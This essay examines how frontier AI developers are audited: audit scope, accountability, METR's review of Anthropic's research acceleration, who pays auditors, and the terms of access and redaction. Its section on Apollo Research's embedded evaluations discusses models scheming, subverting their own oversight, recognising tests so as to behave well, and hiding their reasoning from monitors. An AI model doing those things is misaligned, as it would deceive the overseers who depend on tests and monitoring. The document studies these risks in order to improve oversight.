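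To avoid such errors, the lead auditor in the proposal by Brundage and colleagues examines models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. Hardware matters because a company that cannot account for all its computing power may not understand its own activities, or may be hiding a training run. Governance covers who makes decisions and under what pressures, which helps the auditor judge how far to trust a document and its author.

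An audit this broad would take a long time, and the paper acknowledges that the company level is hard to achieve in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with just three areas that outsiders can already assess: how a developer monitors its internal agents, what permissions and security controls it places on them, and whether its models are aligned. The two proposals are compatible as long as auditors who do a partial audit state plainly which parts of the company they left out.

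### Who answers for the result

No small team knows enough about biology, computer security, alignment and corporate governance to audit a developer in all four areas. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that a lead auditor bring in subcontractors or form a consortium. At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for several years while many specialists contribute. A biologist might measure how much the model helps a novice with laboratory work, a security firm might try to steal a file, and an alignment group might look for deception. The lead auditor combines their findings and is responsible for the conclusion about the company.

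This arrangement can leave gaps between the specialists' assignments. For example, the biologist may correctly report that the filters stop dangerous requests, and the security firm may correctly report that the public service is hard to break into, but neither was asked to examine what happens if someone steals the weights and runs the model without filters. Each specialist can say that the question was outside its contract, and the lead can say that it relied on the specialists. As a result, nobody may feel responsible for the audit as a whole, even if every part of it was done competently.

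Besides collecting the specialists' reports, the lead auditor has to look for risks that no specialist's contract covers and make each specialist list the assumptions it relied on. The lead must also know enough to challenge a specialist's finding, so general auditing skill may not be enough. If the lead signs one conclusion on the whole audit, outsiders at least know who is responsible for a gap.

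AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes a looser arrangement than a single lead auditor. Developers would host several evaluation organisations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with company staff. This protects readers because a lead auditor can leave out disagreements to produce one verdict. But the letter does not name anyone to judge the company as a whole. The two approaches would work well together if a lead auditor signed the overall conclusion and specialists could publish dissents.

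It can also be unclear who inside the company is responsible for acting on an assessment. Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to be formally accountable for the response, and serious or unresolved concerns to go to the board or another oversight body. But such a body may not act. Discussing the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review and had not done so.

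### METR's review of the August 2026 Risk Report

METR reviewed the automated-research section of that report as part of a longer investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. That investigation is the most complete example so far of the steps above.

Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report on August 14. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet doubling its speed. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a close reading by a security blogger, found Anthropic noticeably less confident in that rating than before. Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning its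 models scored too high for the tests to measure them.

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that meeting the threshold requires two conditions. First, the company observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to its research. Second, the increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

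METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had access from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports about fifteen interviews with staff. METR also saw training metrics, figures on computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. The audit was almost entirely what Shlegeris calls evidence analysis.

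*The tests.* The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports these estimates of how fast the score has risen since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate:

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
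| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

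Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They relied on other evidence besides the index, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative.

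METR then had to estimate how much of the increase came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Staff were less help on this question, since one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor and Anthropic's employees had no consensus.

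In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, shows that the figure could be consistent with overall progress only doubling in speed. Progress comes from better software and more computing power. If each supplied half of past progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of software progress requires nine times as much labour. Cotra's full estimate is about 10 times as much, though this is very uncertain. It is close to the poll average, but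 employees voting with emoji could have arrived at a similar number for many other reasons.

METR concluded that the risk was low and that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold. These findings are consistent because an early-warning threshold should trigger while the risk is still low.

Much of the case that Anthropic had crossed the threshold came from Anthropic itself. The public report put the speedup at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement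 may have been accurate, but it left out how close to two the company thought the speedup was, which only a reviewer with the private version could have found.

The two sides may also have been measuring different things. Suppose progress runs at twice its old rate and AI supplies 80% of the increase. Without AI the rate would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7, which is less than double. The threshold requires only that the doubling be plausibly due to AI, so a company could cross it while truthfully saying that AI has not made its research twice as fast.

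Two considerations weigh against the conclusion that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The policy compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI contributed much, while METR's baseline is a longer period that includes a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. A faster baseline would lower the ratio. METR's main estimate is also for October, while the review concerns July. "Plausibly crossed" is a fair verdict on this evidence. Cotra goes further and concludes from the investigation that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but she had not seen the unredacted version. Anthropic also moved toward that view, saying in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

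METR's finding of low risk covers Anthropic's models as of July 15, but METR published it sixteen weeks later, on November 5. By then Anthropic had released newer models, which the finding does not cover. If AI progress is twice as fast as it was two years ago, a review of this kind also goes out of date about twice as fast.

The engagement does not clearly fit one assurance level. It resembles AAL-2 in its length and its use of interviews and internal records. But it covered only one risk, and METR did not test the newest models, whereas even an AAL-1 auditor would test the system under review. Auditors would do better to state the depth and breadth of such a review separately than to assign it a single level.

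### Apollo's proposal to test claims directly

METR started with a broad question about acceleration and ended with an estimate. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising an assessment around tests of the developer's specific safety claims. The paper deals with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) focuses on subversion, meaning any attempt by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control mechanisms. It sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue developing frontier AI safely, each of which requires different evidence.

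| Claim | What would count against it | Why it is hard to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | A training task on which a model scored better by evading oversight | A developer may use a very large number of training tasks |
| Strong tests suggest the model has no tendency towards subversion | A test in which the model attempts it | The model may recognise the test and behave well |
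| The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally | One genuine attempt in the logs | The evaluator needs logs of all internal use |
| The company would detect subversive reasoning | A planted example that the monitoring misses | A model may learn to hide its reasoning in new ways |

The third claim depends on the fourth, because clean logs prove little if monitoring can miss subversive reasoning. An evaluator should therefore test the monitoring first, and stating the claims separately makes that order clear. The third claim is also strict, since under Apollo's standard a single attempt at subversion would falsify it even if the attempt did no harm. Anthropic's August report makes a weaker claim about misalignment in general, that the expected harm from known cases is low.

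Apollo Research has begun to try this. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, published on November 16, 2026, announces that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four areas that match the four claims. The pilot will show whether an evaluator can get evidence good enough to falsify a claim. It covers only one kind of risk, so even if it finds no problems, most of an audit of OpenAI would still need to be done.

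When a claim has a yes-or-no answer, it is harder for the developer to describe an awkward finding as a matter of emphasis. Such claims work less well for quantities. For example, the main public measurement could neither confirm nor refute the claim "AI has not doubled our pace of research", because METR's interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. For claims like this, the auditor should ask the developer to publish its estimate and range, and then check both.

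Developers could also avoid trouble by claiming little. Apollo addresses this for scheming by writing the list of required claims itself, but leaves other risks to someone else. An auditor who only tests claims may also miss a danger that nobody thought to make a claim about. In February, Anthropic's argument concerned models that could fully automate research, and METR objected that it overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before then. By August, Anthropic's revised threshold was about this kind of acceleration. METR could raise the objection because it reviewed the whole argument as well as the individual claims.

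## Who pays the auditor

In February, METR told Anthropic that the company's argument about automated research had a gap. METR had no fee at stake, whereas an auditor under contract would have risked losing a client. In most industries, the company being audited chooses its auditor, agrees on a price and decides whether to renew the contract. The weakness of this arrangement, called "auditee pays", is that the people who rely on the report have no say over who writes it.

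A company choosing its own auditor can influence the audit without asking for anything improper. It can invite several firms to describe how they would do the work, then hire the one whose approach looks least likely to cause trouble. Other firms will notice which approach won and have a reason to propose something similar when they bid for the next contract.

### What an adverse report costs

A simple model shows what an auditor has to weigh. Suppose the auditor has found a serious fault and can either report it or leave it out. The client pays a yearly fee F. The auditor values money due in a year at a fraction δ of the same sum today, which economists call the discount factor. If the client would otherwise stay indefinitely, its future fees are worth

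δF + δ²F + δ³F + … = δF/(1 − δ)

Reporting the fault loses the client with probability p. If the auditor conceals it, the fault comes out anyway with probability q, and the auditor then suffers a loss L from lawsuits, fines and a damaged reputation. An auditor who cares only about money reports the fault only if

qL > p·δF/(1 − δ)

As an illustration with invented numbers, take a fee of $2 million, a discount factor of 0.8, a 50% chance of losing the client and a 10% chance that a concealed fault comes out. The future fees are worth $8 million, so reporting costs $4 million on average. Concealment has to cost more than that on average, which means L must exceed $40 million. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

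| Change to the example | L must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | $40 million |
| The client also buys $8 million of other services a year, and would stop | $200 million |
| The chance of losing the client falls from 50% to 10% | $8 million |
| Outside re-checks raise the chance of discovery from 10% to 30% | $13 million |
| The client has guaranteed the next four years of fees | $16 million |

Consulting work does the most damage to an auditor's independence, because an auditor that displeases its client risks losing the whole relationship, and the audit fee may be a small part of that. A guaranteed contract helps at first, but by its final year the amount at risk is back at $40 million.

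The example is crude. F should be the profit on the fee, and with a 25% margin the base figure drops to $10 million. However, if a concealed fault takes five years to surface, L has to be about three times as large. The model leaves out professional pride and the chance that a strict auditor attracts clients whose investors want a strict audit. It also doesn't cover the more common temptation to report the fault in softer words. It is hard to prove later that the wording was too mild, so q is very low in that case.

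Auditors may favor their clients without deliberately calculating what they stand to gain. Some psychologists argue that people closely involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even when they try. If that were the only cause of bias, changing how auditors are paid would do little good, but an experiment on factory pollution in India suggests that it can help.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

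In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private firm visits each plant three times a year, measures what comes out of the plant's pipes and chimneys, and reports to the state regulator. The safeguards looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

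Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors presumably did not take all the readings they reported.

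With the regulator's help, the researchers assigned 233 of 473 plants at random to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
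- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges re-checked a sample of plants under the old system to let the researchers compare it with the new one. In 29% of audits under the old system, auditors reported a reading below the legal limit when the re-check found it above. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they looked less suspicious than a sudden drop to very low readings would have. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

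Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, and most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants. Their owners had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The most telling result for AI is that the same audit firms reported more truthfully where the plant did not choose or pay them. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once, so differences in skill or character between firms do not explain the improvement. An AI auditor's reputation for integrity is therefore not a good reason to leave the payment arrangements alone. The safeguards that failed in Gujarat (certification, rotation and the threat of expulsion) also resemble much of what people now propose for AI auditors.

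METR's autumn review of Anthropic took roughly 28 person-weeks and covered a single risk. If a firm offered to audit a whole developer for less than the cost of that much labour, the low price would be a warning sign that it may plan to skip some of the work.

The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of re-checks or higher pay. They have non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year, and they give plausible reasons why the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, auditors on higher pay could still take bribes. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get rehired, even with re-checks. And auditors who are randomly assigned but paid less than an audit costs cannot afford to do the work. In the model, random assignment pushes p towards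 zero and re-checks raise q.

The re-checks would be the hardest part to copy. A second team in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, and a second AI auditor could rerun a fifth of the benchmark tests or recount a sample of a monitoring system's alarms. But no instrument can determine whether a company has plausibly crossed a threshold for automated research. METR analyzed the public data in different reasonable ways and got widely different answers. Paying auditors to agree with a re-check on such a question would reward them for guessing the second assessor's judgment.

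Randomly assigning auditors is easy with hundreds of similar plants and dozens of interchangeable audit firms, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers and very few organisations able to examine them. The regulator in Gujarat could close a plant or cut off its electricity, yet about 30% of the plants under the new system filed no audit in either year. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. The experiment is good evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid can corrupt an audit and that a reform can fix this, but it is weaker evidence for any particular reform in AI.

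### Enron and the rating agencies

Enron, an American energy-trading company, collapsed in December 2001 after using outside partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Senior Andersen partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and decided to do so. According to an internal note of the meeting, fees could reach $100 million a year. A technical specialist at Andersen had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and soon after the meeting, following complaints from Enron, Andersen took the specialist off its Enron work.

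The case fits the model less well than its reputation suggests. With the same probabilities and discount factor as before, $52 million a year gives a threshold of about $1 billion. Andersen's worldwide revenue was over $9 billion a year, and the scandal destroyed the firm, so it had far more than $1 billion to lose. A firm that calculated correctly would have reported the faults. The people making the decisions probably faced different incentives from the firm as a whole. The partner in charge of the Enron account owed much of his standing to it, while thousands of other partners and employees shared the loss. The partners may also have thought discovery much less likely than it was. An AI auditor should therefore look at both its total income and how it rewards the person who leads each engagement.

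Enron is one case, and broader accounting research is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditor showed more signs of managing their reported earnings. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a company might fail. Auditors may be firmer about a warning that could bring a lawsuit than about smaller judgements. AI audits involve many judgements and so far carry little legal risk.

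American lawmakers responded to Enron without changing who pays auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed auditors of public companies under a new oversight body, the PCAOB, and restricted the other services they could sell to companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

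Credit ratings offer more systematic evidence. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debt, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of the effect of this arrangement. One of them, Griffin and Tang (2011), examined a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, bundles of loans that banks sold in slices before the financial crisis of 2008. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Since both teams worked for the same agency, a general lack of expertise cannot explain the difference.

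Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers pay and one that investors pay. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the model predicts when F rises. The evidence is observational, so other differences between the agencies could explain some of the gap. Payment by investors also creates bias, since an investor who already owns a bond may not welcome a downgrade.

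In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that issuers would pay them up front. An issuer could then no longer withhold payment because it disliked a rating, though it could still take its next bond to another agency. An AI auditor could insist on the same terms without any new law.

### An industry with few clients

Rules limit how much a financial auditor can depend on one client. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when a public company supplies more than 15% of a firm's total fees for two years in a row, and normally requires the firm to resign if this goes on for five. Britain's standard sets the limit at 10% for listed companies and 15% for most others.

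An auditor that specialises in frontier AI would find these limits hard to meet. If it had five clients paying equal fees, it would take 20% of its fees from each. It would need seven such clients to get below the international limit of 15%, and ten to get down to the British limit of 10% for listed companies. The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies. An auditor that won all nine would take 11% from each, so even a monopoly would break the British limit. If two firms shared the nine evenly, both would break the international limit.

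The model gives a reason to take the limits seriously. A small auditor cannot lose more than it has. Suppose the worst outcome of a concealed fault is that every client leaves, and that the auditor has n clients paying equal fees. L is then n times the value of one client's future fees, and the condition for reporting shrinks to

n > p/q

With the earlier probabilities, p/q is 5. An auditor with five clients has exactly $40 million of future fees to lose and still has no financial reason to report the fault, but an auditor with six clients does. Fines and personal liability would lower the number of clients needed, while a smaller chance of discovery would raise it.

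A large consulting firm easily meets a limit on the share of income it gets from one client, because most of its income comes from other industries. But Andersen would have met such a limit too, since it received well under 1% of its revenue from Enron. The share measures whether the firm could survive losing a client, but it is a poor measure of how much the people working for that client want to keep it. A small specialist auditor can therefore fail the test while a huge general firm with the same conflict of interest passes.

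### Who pays now

Brundage and colleagues report that AI assessment organisations are funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. METR, the clearest example of philanthropic funding, lists donors that include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled charitable funds. It also receives money from the UK AI Security Institute and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months.

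METR has taken no money from AI companies, but they give it what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. It uses these for general research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer withdrew this subsidy, METR would have to pay for the computing or do less work. The conflict of interest is smaller than with a fee, because free tokens don't fund anyone's salary, but publishing the tokens' market value each year would let readers judge how serious the conflict is.

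METR has become stricter about donations. In an earlier fundraising post, *FYI: METR is actively fundraising!*, it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as none came from senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. That seems wise, since an employee with shares can have as much reason as the company to dislike a damaging report.

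Donors can have such reasons too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between AI companies, charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. He is concerned with perceived as well as actual influence, and he has a point about perception, since a reasonable outsider might well trust an evaluator less after seeing these links.

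He does not show that any donor changed a finding, and a donor has less leverage than a client. METR has many donors, so a displeased one can remove only part of its budget. Donations could also bias an evaluator in the opposite direction, since people who fund research on catastrophic risk may find alarming results more interesting. METR has repeatedly concluded that current risk is low, which is some evidence against this bias.

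Refusing fees also leaves other financial ties in place. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, cites METR's disclosure that one evaluator on the autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. For that person, the prospective salary plays the same role as a fee, whatever METR's policy on fees. He also notes that Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in April 2025, and that OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, a competitor part-owns one of OpenAI's assessors. That might make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI, and readers would need to know about such a bias as much as one in OpenAI's favor.

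Governments can fund evaluations without needing developers as customers. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff, while METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. CAISI, the American institute, has far less money. But public funding depends on ministers and legislators, and a government that wants its national AI companies to succeed has its own interest in the results.

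The largest sum comes from a developer. On September 18, 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* (2026) described the money as a commitment, but Anthropic said only that the companies "expect" to invest it.

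If the companies spend the $2 billion evenly, it comes to $400 million a year, several times the British institute's budget. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and that it was paying because neither exists yet.

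The main conflict is probably Accenture's other business with Anthropic, not the fee. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of it. But Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group that made it one of Accenture's select strategic partners, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture also sells clients help adopting the models that Faculty will examine. A finding that Claude was unsafe for businesses would hurt those sales, even if Anthropic renewed the contract.

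The open letter on embedded evaluators that the AI Evaluator Forum published on the same day calls for evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer, and for funding that would continue even if the results were unflattering. Accenture fails the first condition on any ordinary reading. In October Anthropic set out its own criteria, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can truthfully say that it does not depend on a client this small, but dependence is not the main problem.

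METR also works inside Anthropic and takes no fee, so it may find what Accenture leaves out if the two teams examine the same areas. A long contract could also protect the auditor's independence, provided that Anthropic cannot cancel it after a bad report. The companies could strengthen both protections by publishing the cancellation terms and having METR or another unpaid group repeat a random sample of Faculty's tests.

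### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternative sources of payment: insurers, business customers in high-stakes sectors, an industry-wide levy, or a pool run by a regulator. They don't recommend any of these yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The Gujarat study is one of the few sources of such evidence.

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has good reason to hire an accurate auditor. This works best for ordinary losses, such as a faulty model that costs a customer money, and badly for catastrophes. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer has no more financial reason to prevent a $50 billion disaster than a $500 million one. Some insurers have also asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks altogether. Because insurers compete for premiums, a developer could shop for a lenient insurer just as it might have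 shopped for a lenient auditor.

Business customers, such as hospitals and banks, want to know whether the AI systems they buy work. Together they could pay for a serious examination, but each would prefer to let the others pay. They also care most about the products they buy, while the danger from unreleased models inside a developer falls mainly on people who are not its customers. Relying on customers for money would therefore probably leave audits of unreleased models underfunded, although an auditor's inside access is most valuable there.

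*Levies and pooled funds.* Developers could pay into a common fund that hires the auditors. If their combined revenue were $100 billion, a levy of just 0.1% would raise $100 million, more than METR raised in its record half-year of commitments. The money would still come from the companies being audited, but no company could punish an auditor by withholding its own fee. Control of the fund matters, because an industry body that answers to the developers might favour auditors they all find comfortable. A legal obligation to pay is safer than a voluntary pool, which a company could leave after a bad report, taking its contribution with it.

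*Assignment by a regulator* is the option closest to the Gujarat system and the one that most reduces the developer's power over the auditor. It needs a law and a regulator that can tell a competent auditor from a poor one. Specialists are so few that a purely random draw could send a biosecurity group to examine a company's computing hardware. The regulator could instead draw from a short list of qualified bidders without conflicts of interest, which would keep some of the protection against the developer's influence. Someone would still have to fund the audits. The researchers in Gujarat raised the central fund themselves for the study, so they did not test whether a levy on the plants would have worked as well.

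Combining a levy with assignment by a regulator would, in principle, easily fill that last gap. Developers would pay, and the regulator would choose the auditor, set the fee and decide on renewal. This is the best of these schemes for audits of catastrophic risk, where insurers' and customers' potential losses are smallest relative to everyone else's.

### The case for fees

Defenders of client fees can reply that an independent auditor is of little use if it has no staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. If every developer asked for an audit at the highest assurance levels, existing organisations could not meet the demand. METR has said that fundraising limits its recruitment, since it competes for staff with AI companies whose pay has risen enormously. Developers have the money now, while a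 levy might take years to pass into law. Fees also grow with the industry, but donations may not.

This argument strongly supports using developers' money, but it gives much weaker support for letting each developer choose its auditor. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 privately paid audit firms competed hard on price, and nearly a third of their audits were falsely reassuring. Honest work cost more, with the central fund paying almost twice what plants had been paying. A fee market can therefore grow quickly by selling cheaper, less useful audits, and buyers who want a clean report have no reason to complain.

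Fees may still be the right choice for a few years, particularly for work that another team can check, such as penetration tests or reruns of a developer's benchmarks. The case for funding from donors, governments or a levy is considerably stronger for judgements about catastrophic risk, which are hard to re-check and where a concealed fault may be discovered too late to matter. None of those sources would make an auditor fully independent of the developer, which still controls what the auditor can see.

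## How access terms decide what an evaluator can say

Even an evaluator that refuses all fees has to sign an agreement on what it may examine and publish before a developer gives it access. Depending on the terms, readers may get the evidence, only the conclusion, or the conclusion with no indication that anything was left out.

### From private evidence to a public conclusion

For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, METR received three kinds of unpublished evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. It also used evidence it already had, such as its time-horizon measurements of Claude models. METR tried to mark where unpublished material had informed a conclusion, so readers could tell when they were taking its word about material they could not examine themselves.

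Buck Shlegeris uses the term "evidence-laundering" for evaluations whose conclusions depend on facts that the report leaves out. He does not mean it as an insult and expects to pick a less loaded term. Suppose an evaluator reads a company's logs to find out how staff respond to alarms from a monitoring system. If the evaluator reports that staff looked into 430 of the 500 alarms in March, readers have to trust the numbers but can decide for themselves whether 86% is good enough, so Shlegeris would not count that as laundering. If the evaluator reports only that, based on private facts, the response looks acceptable, readers also have to trust the evaluator's idea of what is acceptable.

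An evaluator can avoid the problem by relying only on facts its readers can see. Shlegeris lists Redwood's own review of OpenAI's chain-of-thought training as an example (a chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). A conclusion can also depend on the evaluator's secrets, such as METR's private test tasks, which METR can publish without anyone's permission. In Shlegeris's table, projects that only analyse evidence withhold either the company's secrets or none. Access terms therefore matter most for overall judgements about a company's risk, which usually rest on that kind of analysis.

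Private evaluation serves the public better when the details would help an attacker and the question has a clear standard. A hospital that buys an AI system needs to know whether the developer fixed the vulnerabilities a penetration test found, but publishing the unfixed ones would make the hospital less safe. Developers also share more when they know their secrets won't be published, so an evaluator that insisted on publishing everything might see only what the company already planned to publish.

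Letting readers see the evidence matters more when experts disagree about what the facts mean. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this applies to the risk of losing control of AI. Scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and she finds companies' claims about this too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence than certify those claims. Like Shlegeris, she accepts that readers must trust evaluators not to lie, but she does not want readers to have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions.

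Cotra expects three benefits from publishing the evidence. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they now learn about mainly from public documents because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company employees from going faster, could help set standards. Outsiders could also tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one, which is very hard when each publishes only its verdict.

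METR, Cotra's employer, came fairly close to this standard in its August report on the Hugging Face break-in. The report has an appendix on methods, though METR withheld its prompts and code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. But the incident was already public, and a developer has more to lose when an investigation covers its ongoing research.

### Notice that something is missing

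If a developer can remove material from a report, readers need to know whether it did. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 in 100 developers have a serious problem, that evaluators always find it, and that developers redact it half the time. Ten reports then describe a serious problem and 90 do not, but ten of those 90 conceal one. A report that describes no serious problem therefore has a 10 in 90, or 11%, chance of concealing one.

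Now suppose the evaluators can say whether the developer redacted anything. Developers with no serious problem also redact, to protect trade secrets. If 30% of them do, there are 24 harmless redacted reports alongside the ten harmful ones, and 56 reports with no redactions. Readers can rely on those 56. For the 34 redacted reports, the chance of a hidden problem rises to 10 in 34, or 29%.

If every developer always redacts something, a notice of redaction gives readers no information, and the chance goes back to 11%. This is a realistic worry for reports based on inside access, because all frontier developers have trade secrets. An evaluator therefore also needs the right to say whether the redacted material affected its conclusions. It also helps if the contract limits redaction to certain kinds of information, such as trade secrets, so that a developer can't remove a finding just because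 it is embarrassing.

### The pledges of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this kind of inside access in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026. He wanted every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and he committed Anthropic to it without waiting for the others. The evaluators would check whether a company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Four days later, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that a bank supervisor has a regulator's authority, while Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

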